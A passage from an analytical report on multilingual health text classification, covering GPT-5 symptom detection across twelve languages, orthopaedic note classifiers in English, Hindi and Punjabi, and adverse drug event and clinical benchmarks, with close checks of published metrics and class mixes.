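| Thai | 0.742 | 0.857 | 0.780 | Mid |
| Malay | 0.699 | 0.814 | 0.735 | Mid |
| Filipino | 0.684 | 0.802 | 0.731 | Mid |
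| Indonesian | 0.689 | 0.807 | 0.731 | Mid |
| Khmer | 0.692 | 0.828 | 0.728 | Low |
| Burmese | 0.682 | 0.826 | 0.726 | Low |
| Lao | 0.658 | 0.820 | 0.716 | Low |

When GPT-5 reports a symptom in a Lao post, it is usually right (precision 0.820), but it misses about a third of the symptoms (recall 0.658), compared with 23% in Japanese. These averages count every symptom equally. If an agency used the same alarm threshold for both languages, an outbreak would have to grow larger among Lao speakers to reach it.

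The model does best in the languages with the most resources, meaning text and labelled data, but scores don't fall steadily as resources decrease. The largest gap, 4.5 points, is between Thai and Malay, which are in the same resource class, and the six languages below that gap are within two points of each other. Khmer has higher average precision and recall than Filipino or Indonesian but a lower macro-F1, which can happen when a few symptoms have high precision and very low recall. The overall scores therefore don't fully show which symptoms the model misses in each language.

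### The breakdown by symptom

The following figures are averages over the twelve languages.

| Symptom | Positive posts | Recall | Standard deviation of recall across languages | Precision | Posts flagged per 100 true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 77 | 0.903 | 0.019 | 0.851 | 106 |
| Diarrhoea | 64 | 0.857 | 0.023 | 0.940 | 91 |
| Influenza | 24 | 0.806 | 0.129 | 0.613 | 131 |
| Cold | 90 | 0.742 | 0.054 | 0.906 | 82 |
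| Hay fever | 46 | 0.685 | 0.209 | 0.826 | 83 |
| Fever | 93 | 0.667 | 0.052 | 0.797 | 84 |
| Cough | 80 | 0.645 | 0.023 | 0.968 | 67 |
| Runny nose | 123 | 0.427 | 0.059 | 0.858 | 50 |

The last column is recall divided by precision, which gives the number of posts flagged for each true case. The values are approximate because they come from averages over the languages. For an agency that counts posts, this ratio matters more than F1, because a miss and a false alarm cancel out in a count.

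Hay fever scores split the languages into two groups. The average F1 for hay fever is 0.865 in Japanese, English, French, German, Arabic and Thai, and 0.607 in the other six, the same six that fall below the step in the overall scores. Because macro-F1 is the average across eight symptoms, this 25.8-point difference adds 3.2 points to the macro-F1 gap between the groups, about half of the total 6.2 points.

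Jannah and colleagues suggest that the model has seen less about hay fever in Southeast Asian languages because people in Southeast Asia write about it less than people in Europe, North America or Japan. Detection of hay fever improved substantially when they added examples to the prompt, which fits this explanation. The translations may also play a part. MedWeb's English posts often use "allergies" where the Japanese posts specify pollen allergy, and the translators for at least five of the languages received both versions. A translator who worked from the English could have chosen a word for allergies in general, leaving out any mention of hay fever. But the model did well in French, German and Arabic, whose translators also received both versions, so translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

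Diarrhoea, headache, cough and fever have similar scores in every language, although the model misses about a third of coughs and fevers. An agency could accept that if it mainly wanted to follow changes over time, because a system that always finds two thirds of coughs will still show when coughs double. The hay fever results would be more misleading, because a comparison between countries would show little hay fever among Lao or Indonesian speakers even if it were common. Agencies also need the hay fever label to rule out infection when many people start sneezing at once.

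Influenza is instead overcounted, with about 131 posts flagged for every 100 true ones. Jannah, Aco and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Symptom Detection on Social Media*, describe it as the only symptom with lower precision than recall, though their figures show the same for headache to a much smaller degree. False positives for influenza are hard to correct for because many come from people who mention it without having it, and such posts become more common when influenza is in the news. The paper points out that Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, put the 2012–13 peak at nearly double its true level.

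That earlier study tested six older models on the same posts in seven languages and found much worse over-prediction. On average, the models flagged nearly four times the true number of influenza posts in English and six times in Japanese. Most of this excess is gone with GPT-5, but the size of what remains is uncertain because each language has only 24 positive posts.

### Labelling rules missing from the prompt

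Runny nose has the lowest recall by far, and Jannah and colleagues warn that a surveillance system may miss many real cases. But part of the problem is probably that GPT-5's prompt includes the general labelling rules but not the one for hay fever. Aramaki and colleagues told the annotators to count hay fever as a case of runny nose, even if the post does not mention a nose, so "My wife's allergies are acting up, it seems rough" is positive for both. The test set has 123 posts that are positive for runny nose and 46 that are positive for hay fever, so hay fever posts could make up as much as 37% of the runny nose cases. An agency looking for infections wouldn't want to count those posts anyway, so some of GPT-5's misses may be harmless.

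The annotators accepted a suspicion ("maybe it's a cold") as positive for every symptom except influenza, but GPT-5 was instructed to accept suspicions for all eight. If it followed that instruction exactly, it would label "I think I might have the flu" as influenza, which would be scored as a false alarm. The older models had the same instructions, so this can't explain why they did so much worse than GPT-5. Cough has a similar mismatch, because MedWeb's category includes sore throats but the prompt mentions only "cough". This may be why precision for cough is so high and recall so low in every language.

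The influenza labels are also the least certain. The annotators agreed on 98.5% of all labels in the full set of 2,560 posts, but most of those labels are easy negatives. They disagreed about influenza in 68 posts, and only 130 posts were finally labeled positive for it. For runny nose, they disagreed about 53 posts, and 499 posts were finally labeled positive.

A system trained on labelled posts can pick up conventions like these without a written rule. In *NTCIR13 MedWeb Task*, Iso, Ruiz and colleagues, who won the MedWeb competition, compared two ways of training on the Japanese posts. A network that learned the eight labels together got all of them right for 82.3% of posts, against 76.7% with a separate classifier for each label. The team attributes the gain to connections between diseases.

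### Words that cover two labels

*Sipon* in Filipino and *pilek* in Indonesian can each mean either a cold or a runny nose. In both languages, GPT-5 labelled a post about a cold as runny nose, which counts as two errors, a missed cold and a false alarm for runny nose. But the "cold" label came from the Japanese original, and a Filipino doctor who saw only the translation might have chosen either label, so it is debatable whether the model was wrong.

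Words like these can lower the score for one symptom while raising it for another. In 2025, Jannah and colleagues found that Filipino and Indonesian scored well below the other languages on colds and well above them on runny noses. Averaging over symptoms would hide much of this difference. In the GPT-5 results, precision varies more between languages for runny nose than for any other symptom, with a standard deviation of 0.149. One would expect this if a few languages had words that led the model to apply the label wrongly.

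An agency would lose little by merging colds and runny noses in languages that use one word for both. The Malay phrase *demam selesema* is a harder problem because it can mean influenza or a cold. Confusing the two could trigger a false influenza alert or hide a real outbreak, but merging them would remove a distinction the agency needs.

Indonesians also use *meriang* and *masuk angin* for feeling unwell, which can include having a cold. These expressions may be rare in posts translated from Japanese, so real Indonesian posts could be harder to classify than the test posts.

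### Correcting one type of error at a time

To find out why the answers differed between languages, Jannah and colleagues took the 296 posts on which GPT-5's mistakes differed between languages. They read a sample of these and defined four types of error:

- **Explicit mention:** The model finds a symptom only when the post names it. One post is positive for influenza and fever. GPT-5 missed the fever in English but found it in Malay, where the post includes the word *demam* (fever).
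- **Cross-lingual variation:** Languages express a symptom differently, as with *sipon*.
- **Overgeneralisation:** The model adds a symptom that often accompanies the one in the post. It added fever to a post about a cold and a headache in English and Malay.
- **Context misinterpretation:** The model reacts to a word and overlooks the context. One post mentions flu but makes clear that the person does not have influenza. GPT-5 got this right in English and Arabic but wrong in German and French.

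The labels are rather demanding. In *UE and Nikon at the NTCIR-13 MedWeb Task*, Tran, Kobayashi and colleagues describe a post that is labelled positive for both influenza and fever, although the writer says only that they have the flu and can't go out. A model loses credit if it doesn't infer fever from influenza, but also if it infers fever from a cold and a headache.

GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, then assigned a main error type to each post. To estimate how much each type lowered macro-F1, the researchers corrected every wrong answer in the posts of that type, left all other answers unchanged, and recomputed macro-F1 over all 7,680 texts. The increase in macro-F1 is the estimate for that type. They repeated this for two other prompts, one with worked examples (few-shot prompting) and one with the rules in the language of the post.

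| | English rules | English rules with examples | Rules in the post's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 before correction | 0.761 | 0.810 | 0.771 |
| Posts in the error analysis | 296 | 270 | 293 |
| Gain from correcting explicit mention | 9.3 points | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| Gain from correcting cross-lingual variation | 4.7 points | 4.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Gain from correcting context misinterpretation | 4.1 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |
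| Gain from correcting overgeneralisation | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

Cross-lingual variation was the most common type of error with every prompt, but under the main prompt explicit mention lowered performance about twice as much. This is probably because the frequency count includes each post once, no matter how many of its language versions the model got wrong. An ambiguous word may affect only one or two languages. When a post only implies a symptom, the model can miss it in most of the twelve, so correcting that post fixes many answers. A developer who set priorities by counting posts would therefore start with the problem that affects performance less.

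Adding examples raised macro-F1 by 4.9 points and more than halved the performance loss from explicit mention, but hardly changed the loss from cross-lingual variation. The improvement was clearest for hay fever, fever and runny nose. Annotators sometimes gave the fever and runny nose labels to posts that named only another illness, so GPT-5 may have learned from the examples some of the conventions that the written rules left out. Putting the rules in the local language raised macro-F1 by only one point.

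Jannah and colleagues chose the English prompt without examples for their main results because it had the smallest differences in performance between languages. The prompt with examples had a higher average but larger differences, so an agency would have to decide whether average performance or equality between languages matters more.

The estimated effect of each error type is rough. People checked only about 5% of GPT-5-mini's decisions (around 15 of the 296 posts). Even if all 15 were right, the model could have put nearly a fifth of the posts in the wrong category. When a post contains several types of error, the method attributes all of them to the main type. It also assumes that each type can be corrected completely without side effects, but a real change to the prompt may fix some answers and spoil others.

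### The effect of translating from Japanese

Japanese may have an advantage because the posts were originally written in it, but it ranked first only for GPT-5. In the 2026 study, English did best among the high-resource languages for the open models. In 2025, English ranked first on average for the six older models, and Japanese ranked fourth of seven. Any such advantage therefore seems to depend on the model.

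Translation can also make posts easier to classify. In the original competition, systems got all eight labels right for an average of 72% of posts in Japanese, 77% in English and 81% in Chinese. Wakamiya and colleagues suggest that translation may have removed some ambiguity, and they call for tests that start from other languages. Tran and colleagues explain that Japanese sentences often leave out the subject, which an English translator usually has to supply. Since the labels depend on who is ill, the translation can give the classifier a clue missing from the original.

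The competition averages are weak evidence for this, because each language had a different set of teams. The four teams that entered both Japanese and English averaged 77.5% in Japanese and 76.0% in English. However, the organisers ran two simple classifiers in every language, which scored about 2 and 5 points higher in English.

The classifiers that Jannah and colleagues trained on MedWeb posts did not show the general gap between Southeast Asian and other languages, which suggests that most of the information the labels depend on survived translation. This makes poor translation a less likely cause of the low scores in Southeast Asian languages. Language models adapted to these languages did show the gap. However, training on MedWeb could have taught the classifiers the translators' habits, such as using a general word for allergy only to mean hay fever. GPT-5 could not have learned those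 habits from its main prompt.

The scores may not apply to real social media. The imitation posts have no hashtags, links or replies, and some of the translations may be more formal than real tweets. The writers also had to include a symptom in every post. A live feed would contain many more posts from people who are not ill, and false alarms from those posts could lower precision well below the test levels.

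## Orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi

Unlike the translated social media posts, notes that doctors write for their own patients can have a different mix of conditions in each language. In a May 2026 study, Ali and colleagues used orthopaedic notes from a hospital in Pakistan that works with hospitals in India. After removing duplicates and notes with little information, they kept 134,979 notes, about a third in each of English, Hindi and Punjabi. According to the paper, none of the notes is a translation.

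Each note belongs to one of six classes: spinal, musculoskeletal, bone, hip, other or unknown. "Unknown" is for notes with too little evidence for a specific class. It is a label like the other five and does not mean the system defers the note.

The researchers tested on two datasets. The natural dataset has all the notes, with each language's original mix of classes. The balanced dataset has 18,000 notes, 1,000 from each class in each language. The researchers used 70% of each dataset for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for the final test. The balanced test set therefore has about 900 notes per language, 150 from each class.

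Most of the study concerns encoders, which are language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. A small classifier then turns the numbers into a label. The researchers trained five encoders on the notes: DistilBERT, a small model built mainly for English; XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, which cover many languages; IndicBERT, which specialises in Indian languages; and their own IndicBERT-HPA. IndicBERT-HPA adds one adapter for Hindi and another for Punjabi, each a small set of extra layers that adjusts the numbers representing the note. The numbers for English notes go straight to the classifier.

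The study also tested three open chat models from 2023, DeepSeek 7B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, without training them on the notes. They received each note in its own language, with the six permitted labels in English. These models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a chat model could classify these notes today.

### The best model on average

These are the encoders' results on the balanced test.

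| Encoder | Macro-F1, English | Macro-F1, Hindi | Macro-F1, Punjabi | Average macro-F1 | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT-HPA | 0.808 | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 11.2 points |
| DistilBERT | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.765 | 3.5 points |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.672 | 0.819 | 0.769 | 0.753 | 0.3 points |
| IndicBERT | 0.525 | 0.667 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.3 points |
| mDeBERTa | 0.318 | 0.394 | 0.393 | 0.368 | 0.8 points |

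All four encoders without adapters, even DistilBERT, score lowest in English. The adapter model scores slightly lower in Punjabi than in English. Every encoder scores highest in Hindi. The class mix can't explain these differences, since it is the same in all three languages, but the English notes may be harder to classify or have less consistent labels.

The adapters are meant to help with Hindi and Punjabi, but the adapter model's largest gain over plain IndicBERT was in English, which doesn't use an adapter. It gained 28 points in English, 18 in Hindi and 21 in Punjabi. Training the adapters alongside the shared encoder could have improved the encoder too, but it is hard to see why English would benefit most. On the natural dataset, the gains were closer to what one would expect, at 7 points in English, 22 in Hindi and 18 in Punjabi.

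The adapter model has the best macro-F1 in Punjabi, but it isn't best for every class. The table compares it with DistilBERT on the balanced Punjabi notes.

| Class | DistilBERT precision | DistilBERT recall | DistilBERT F1 | Adapter model precision | Adapter model recall | Adapter model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal | 0.862 | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.750 |
| Musculoskeletal | 0.783 | 0.725 | 0.753 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
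| Bone | 0.750 | 0.779 | 0.764 | 0.842 | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Hip | 0.805 | 0.870 | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.684 | 0.778 |
| Other | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.925 | 0.806 | 0.861 |
| Unknown | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.779 | 0.851 | 0.838 | 0.844 |

DistilBERT does better than the adapter model on both spinal and hip notes. The two models find nearly the same share of spinal notes, but 28% of the notes that the adapter model labels spinal belong to another class, against 14% for DistilBERT. The adapter model finds 68% of hip notes and DistilBERT finds 87%, a difference of about 28 notes out of 150, which is too large to attribute to chance. On these figures, a clinic that mainly wanted to send Punjabi patients with hip complaints to the right specialist would choose DistilBERT. The adapter model may be labelling the missed hip notes as spinal, but confirming that would take a confusion matrix, which the paper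 doesn't provide.

On the natural dataset, the order reverses. The adapter model has an F1 of about 0.87 for both classes in Punjabi, while DistilBERT's F1 falls to 0.67 for spinal notes and 0.66 for hip notes. DistilBERT's recall for spinal notes dropped from 78% to 64%, which is odd because it was trained on 25 times as many Punjabi spinal notes and they were now the most common class. Both changes would normally raise recall.

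### Calibration

On the balanced test, the model with the best F1 also had the worst calibration. Its calibration error was 15.9 points in English, 9.6 in Hindi and 8.2 in Punjabi. On the natural dataset, it had the lowest average calibration error of the five models, at 7.7 points, so better classification did not always mean less reliable confidence scores. That average hides a large difference between languages, with an error of 4.9 points in English and 10.4 in Punjabi.

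The balanced comparison is also doubtful because three of the encoders have implausibly small calibration errors. In English, for example, XLM-RoBERTa has an accuracy of 69% and a reported calibration error of 0.23 points. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between a model's overall accuracy and its average confidence. On 900 notes, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points even if the model were perfectly calibrated, and sorting the notes into bins would increase the error further. One very low figure could be luck, but XLM-RoBERTa, IndicBERT and mDeBERTa all have errors below one point in all three languages.

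### A rule that reads only the script

In the natural dataset, the three languages have very different mixes of classes.

| Class | English | Hindi | Punjabi | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal | 2.9% | 2.6% | 56.4% | 20.6% |
| Musculoskeletal | 18.3% | 18.3% | 13.6% | 16.7% |
| Bone | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Hip | 53.9% | 53.9% | 4.7% | 37.5% |
| Other | 8.9% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
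| Unknown | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

A program that could recognise a note's script but not read the text could reach an accuracy of 54.8%. If it labelled every note in Latin letters or Devanagari "hip" and every note in Gurmukhi, the script of the Punjabi notes, "spinal", it would be right about 24,245 English notes, 24,267 Hindi notes and 25,393 Punjabi notes, or 73,905 of 134,979. Labelling every note "hip" would give an accuracy of only 37.5%.

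A table split by both language and class would show that the program misses all 2,120 Punjabi hip notes and all 2,460 spinal notes in English and Hindi. Splitting the results by language alone hides these failures, because the accuracies of 53.9%, 53.9% and 56.4% look mediocre but similar. They are also hidden when the results are split only by class, where recall looks excellent at 95.8% for hip notes and 91.2% for spinal notes.

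Macro-F1 is a better warning than overall accuracy. The program's F1 is 0.69 for hip notes, 0.70 for spinal notes and zero for the other four classes, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.23 over the pooled notes. Calculating macro-F1 within each language and averaging the results gives 0.12, because the program uses a single label within each language. The pooled score is nearly twice as high because the program gets credit for telling the languages apart.

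On the natural dataset, the chat model Mistral was less accurate than the rule in every language, with 53.8% in English, 49.5% in Hindi and 47.4% in Punjabi. DeepSeek, another chat model, was also less accurate than the rule in Punjabi, with 55.6%. Both models can sort the notes to some extent, since their average recall over the six classes was at least 44% in every language, compared with 17% for the rule. Accuracy doesn't show this because so many of the notes belong to one class.

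A trained encoder can learn the same shortcut, since the script of every note is part of its input and the training notes have the same lopsided mix. This would lower recall for spinal notes in English and Hindi and for hip notes in Punjabi. The adapter model's reported recall for these three groups is 89%, 92% and 86%, so it doesn't appear to rely heavily on the script. Few papers publish the figures needed to check this. Comparing the languages also requires either a balanced test set or scores standardised to a common class mix.

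### Where the class mix comes from

English and Hindi both have exactly 8,236 musculoskeletal notes, and English and Punjabi both have exactly 6,112 bone notes and 4,013 "other" notes. If the notes in each language were a separate sample, any one of these matches would happen less than once in 200 times, even if the underlying mix were identical. The matches suggest that the samples may not be separate, so the table may not show that Punjabi-speaking patients at this hospital mostly have back trouble and the others mostly have hip trouble.

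Punjabi has only 6,116 musculoskeletal notes, but adding its 2,120 hip notes again gives 8,236. Its 25,393 spinal notes are close to the totals for spinal and hip notes in each of the other languages, 25,529 in English and 25,443 in Hindi.

One would expect these figures if the three parts of the corpus contained versions of largely the same records, with the Punjabi versions sorted differently into spinal, musculoskeletal and hip. That would contradict the statement that none of the notes is a translation, and it would mean that much of the difference in class mix comes from the labelling rather than the patients. Counts alone cannot prove this, but the researchers could settle it by comparing the records.

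Other details of the corpus are also unclear. *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from earlier in May, describes spinal and musculoskeletal conditions as dominant, but the largest class in the later table is hip. The earlier paper also mentions removing "artifacts that induced extreme class imbalance" during cleaning, so the "natural" mix may not be the hospital's own. Neither paper explains how a Pakistani hospital came to have 45,000 Punjabi notes in Gurmukhi, the standard script in India, when people in Pakistan usually write Punjabi in an Arabic-based script.

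The possible overlap could inflate the scores because the researchers split the notes by record, not by patient. Someone who visits the clinic three times may have two notes in the training set and one in the test set, often with much the same history and phrasing. A model can then classify the test note correctly by matching it to the patient's earlier notes, which won't work for new patients. Removing duplicates helps only if the repeated notes are nearly identical.

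If the same record exists in three languages, the problem is much worse. With 70% of the notes in training and each version assigned independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other two versions of a test note is in the training set. A multilingual encoder could match the versions across languages. Keeping all of a patient's notes in the same part of the split would prevent both problems, but the de-identified corpus contains only the text, language and label, so making such a split would require the hospital's records.

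### Checking the published tables

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all come from the same confusion matrix, so when a paper reports several of them, readers can check them against each other to find mistakes. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) sets out numerical tests of whether a paper's scores could have come from the experiment it describes. *mlscorecheck* (2023) extends such tests to more kinds of experiment and provides software for them. Its developers had already used the approach to find systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers on locating blood vessels in retinal images.

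When every class has the same number of notes, accuracy must equal the average recall across classes, so the paper's figures can be checked against each other. On the balanced Punjabi notes, the adapter model's six recalls average 0.7708, which matches the reported accuracy. The English and Hindi figures also agree.

In the earlier paper, Ali and colleagues reported the same six Punjabi recalls with an accuracy of 0.945. They also reported an F1 of 0.947 for Hindi spinal notes, with a precision of 0.738 and a recall of 0.816. This is impossible, because F1 always lies between precision and recall. The later paper fixed the problem by calculating F1 from the reported precision and recall. Its F1 scores therefore have to fall between the two, so the fact that they do is much less reassuring.

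A stricter check uses the fact that an encoder gives every note exactly one label, so the labels should add up to the number of notes. The number of notes it puts in a class is the number truly in the class, times recall, divided by precision. For the adapter model on the balanced Punjabi notes, this gives 163 spinal, 150 musculoskeletal, 128 bone, 114 hip, 131 other and 148 unknown, or about 830 labels for 900 notes (93%). In Hindi, the labels add up to 107% of the notes, and XLM-RoBERTa's English labels on the natural dataset add up to only 82%. Rounding and averaging over the study's three training runs could change these totals by about 1% at most.

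So some of the precision or recall figures in both the earlier and later papers must be wrong. These include figures in the Punjabi rows where the adapter model scored lower than DistilBERT on spinal and hip notes, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The result for the script-only rule is unaffected because it uses only the class counts.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A model that has failed completely can produce a recognisable pattern of scores. Suppose a classifier gives every text the same one of *K* labels, and that label is correct for a share *p* of the texts. Its accuracy is *p*. Its recall is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, so average recall is 1/*K*. Its precision is *p* for the chosen class. Precision is undefined for the other classes because the classifier never predicts them, but by convention it counts as 0, so average precision is *p*/*K*.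 F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for the chosen class and 0 for the others, so macro-F1 is 2*p*/((1 + *p*)*K*).

On the balanced test, Zephyr has exactly the same scores in Hindi and Punjabi. The table compares them with the formulas.

| | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, Hindi and Punjabi | 0.2028 | 0.0406 | 0.2000 | 0.0675 |
| One label, five classes, 100 of 493 notes correct | 0.2028 | 0.0406 | 0.2000 | 0.0675 |
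| One label, six equal classes | 0.1667 | 0.0278 | 0.1667 | 0.0476 |

Zephyr almost certainly gave every Hindi and Punjabi note the same label, so it probably wasn't distinguishing between the notes at all. A reader who saw only the 20% accuracy might mistake this for difficulty with the languages. Possible causes of the identical labels include a badly formatted prompt or a fault in the program that reads the answers, so the score is weak evidence of how well Zephyr knows Hindi or Punjabi.

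The match also suggests that there were five classes, although the paper describes six. The other chat models' accuracies fit this too. All nine equal a whole number of correct answers out of 500 notes in English or 493 in Hindi and Punjabi, which would be about 100 notes for each of five classes. The chat models therefore seem to have been given a different test from the encoders.

In their results, Zephyr's macro-recall averaged over the three languages rises from 0.20 on the balanced notes to 0.61 on the natural ones, and the other two models' scores more than double. Macro-recall should have stayed about the same, because the models had no training on either dataset, the balanced notes are a sample of the natural ones, and recall within each class doesn't depend on how common the class is. Ali and colleagues suggested in the earlier paper that the models could follow the dominant classes,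 but that would raise accuracy, not macro-recall. The two sets of results must therefore come from different procedures.

The F1 scores of the chat models and the encoders aren't directly comparable either. The later paper averages the F1 scores of the classes for the encoders, but calculates F1 from average precision and average recall for the chat models. Opitz and Burst proved that the second method never gives a lower score than the first. For DeepSeek on the balanced Hindi notes, the earlier paper reports an F1 of 0.284 and the later one reports 0.328, with the same precision and recall. The difference in formula can't have lowered the chat models' scores, so it can't explain why the encoders did better.

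### Deferral in each language

Ali and colleagues describe the 5,000 notes in their deferral test as a random subset of the natural test set. The system defers a note to staff if the adapter model's confidence is below 60%, if a doctor-reviewed list of symptoms does not support the label, or if the language of the note looks unusual. The last rule covers unexpected scripts, so a Hindi note typed in Latin letters would normally go to staff even if the model's confidence was high.

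| Language | Accuracy, all notes | Acceptance rate | Accuracy, accepted notes | Wrong labels per 1,000 notes without deferral | Wrong labels accepted per 1,000 notes with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2% | 75% | 85.4% | 268 | 110 |
| Hindi | 71.8% | 72% | 84.6% | 282 | 111 |
| Punjabi | 69.5% | 70% | 83.2% | 305 | 118 |

The rules removed about 60% of the wrong labels in every language. Deferral reduces the gap between Punjabi and English from 37 errors per 1,000 notes to 8, but staff have to read 50 more notes per 1,000 in Punjabi. This is a reasonable trade if they read the deferred notes promptly. If there is a backlog, patients whose notes are in Punjabi are more likely to have to wait.

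But the reported accuracy on these 5,000 notes is 71.5%, more than 16 points below the same model's average of 87.9% on the full natural test. In a random sample of this size, chance would usually move the accuracy by less than one percentage point. The full test has about 20,000 notes and should contain around 2,450 errors. The 5,000 notes would have to include 1,425 of them, so a quarter of the notes would contain nearly 60% of the errors.

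An unusual mix of languages or classes can't explain the difference. The sample has nearly equal numbers of notes in each language. The model's lowest reported recall for any class in any language on the full test is 83%, so its accuracy should be about 83% even on a sample drawn entirely from that class and language. The paper calls the sample a "stress test", but a random sample should be no harder than the rest of the notes. Perhaps the researchers used a different version of the model, or one of the two accuracy figures is wrong.

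The value of deferral depends on which overall accuracy figure is right. If the lower figure is right, most of the deferred notes had wrong labels, so the staff's reading was largely useful. If the true accuracy is 87.9%, the 5,000 notes contain only about 605 errors, and deferring 1,385 notes would send staff at least 780 that the system had already labelled correctly, even if the rules caught every error. After the system deferred the doubtful notes, its accuracy on the rest was 84.4%, lower than the 87.9% reported for accepting every note in the full test.

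## Drug side effects and hospital records: a different dataset for each language

Researchers often build a multilingual benchmark from whatever labelled text already exists in each language. The English part might be hospital notes and the French part published case reports. If a system scores lower in French, the cause could be the language, but it could also be the type of text, the labelling rules or the share of examples in each class. Because these factors change together, which statisticians call confounding, the scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

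### Side effects in social media posts

Patients describe drug side effects on social media, and agencies that monitor drug safety can use these posts alongside other evidence. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media* (Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 studies of software for finding or analysing such posts. Labelled text of this kind is scarce outside English, so researchers collect it from several sources. *A Dataset for Pharmacovigilance in German, French, and Japanese* (2024), for example, combines text from patient forums, social media and clinical reports.

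SMM4H-HeaRD (Social Media Mining for Health and Health Real-World Data) is an annual competition in which teams test their systems on the same data. In 2025 it had six tasks, for which 57 teams registered (Klein, Dasgupta et al., 2025, *Overview of the 10th Social Media Mining for Health (#SMM4H)*). In 2026 it had eight tasks and 110 teams (Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina et al., 2026, *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health (#SMM4H)*).

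In one #SMM4H-HeaRD task, systems decide whether a post mentions an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a drug. In their 2025 call for entries, the organisers offered posts in German, French, Russian and English from platforms such as X and patient forums. The 2026 task added Mandarin and Japanese, and also tested systems on Farsi, for which they had no training examples.

Caron (2025), in *Multilingual and Monolingual Adverse Event Classification using Transformers*, trained the large version of XLM-RoBERTa on the four languages used in 2025 and got a macro-F1 of 0.633. Das, Aich and Chowdhury (2026), in *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026*, started from the same model and got 0.609. The two scores can't be compared directly because the sets of languages differed. Caron also entered a 2025 task on Reddit posts about the shingles vaccine and got an F1 of 0.951. The 32-point gap between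 Caron's two results can't be attributed to working in four languages, since the posts, the labels and the underlying model all differed.

The interpretation of a macro-F1 score also depends on what is averaged. If 10% of posts mention an adverse event, a program that labels every post negative has a macro-F1 of 0.47 over the two classes, only a little below the 2026 average entry's score of 0.547. But if macro-F1 is the average across languages of the F1 for positive posts, the same program scores zero and 0.547 is a respectable result.

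Das and colleagues beat both the average score and the median score of 0.580. The average is lower than the median, so a few teams probably did very badly. The overall scores would look the same whether those teams failed in every language or only in some.

### How the ranking can change between languages

The ranking of systems can change from one language to another even if each system behaves the same way in all of them. Suppose that 5% of the posts in language A mention an adverse event, because they come from a general social network, and that 30% do in language B, because they come from a patient forum. Suppose also that two systems each have the same recall and false alarm rate in both languages.

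| | Recall | False alarms per 100 negative posts | F1, language A | F1, language B | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 70% | 5 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| System 2 | 60% | 2 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

System 2 scores higher overall and in language A, while System 1 scores higher in language B. Both systems score much higher in B than in A, by 24 points for System 1 and 12 for System 2, although neither classifies positive or negative posts any better there. The whole difference comes from the lower prevalence of positive posts in A. When positive posts are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces many false alarms for each correct detection, which lowers precision.

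An agency that monitors posts in one language should therefore choose a system by its results in that language, and check that the test posts resemble the posts it monitors. If the agency mainly wants to avoid missing side effects, it might prefer System 1 in both languages despite that system's lower average.

Das and colleagues' system also receives the language of each post as input. This may help it interpret the words, but it also makes it easier for the system to learn that posts in some languages mention side effects more often, just as a classifier could learn a similar pattern from the script of the orthopaedic notes. This shortcut would help on test posts from the same sources as the training posts, but it could do harm if the agency switched from a patient forum to X.

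Scores are also harder to interpret for languages with little or no training data. In a related 2024 task on marking side effects in patients' texts (Raithel, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), the training data were mostly Japanese and German, with only four French documents, but the test covered all three languages. A low score in French could come from the lack of examples or from the French texts themselves. The same problem arises with Farsi. If the 2026 score gives seven languages equal weight, a system that does 35 points better in Farsi alone gains 5 points overall, which is most of the lead Das and colleagues had over the average entry.

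Organisers could measure the effect of missing training data by training a system with and without the Japanese training posts, then testing both versions on the same labelled Japanese test posts. Any difference in scores would come from the training data. They can't make this comparison for Farsi until someone labels Farsi posts for training.

### An average over 87 tasks

In the SMM4H-HeaRD task, systems at least do the same job in every language. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, combines 87 clinical text tasks of eight types, including classifying texts, finding medical terms, answering questions and writing summaries, across nine languages. Of these tasks, 68 use hospital notes and case reports, and the other 19 use online conversations between patients and doctors.

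The 2025 preprint tested 52 models with three kinds of prompt, and the version published in 2026 extends the comparison to 95 models. The preprint's models include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind current models, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. How the benchmark combines scores still matters to anyone who uses it.

A model's overall score is the plain average of each task's primary measure over all 87 tasks, so each language's weight equals its share of the tasks.

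| Language | Tasks | Share of the overall score | Fall in the overall score if a model does 20 points worse on every task in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35 | 40.2% | 8.0 points |
| Chinese | 16 | 18.4% | 3.7 points |
| Spanish | 14 | 16.1% | 3.2 points |
| Japanese | 5 | 5.7% | 1.1 points |
| German, Russian | 4 each | 4.6% each | 0.9 points each |
| French, Norwegian, Portuguese | 3 each | 3.4% each | 0.7 points each |

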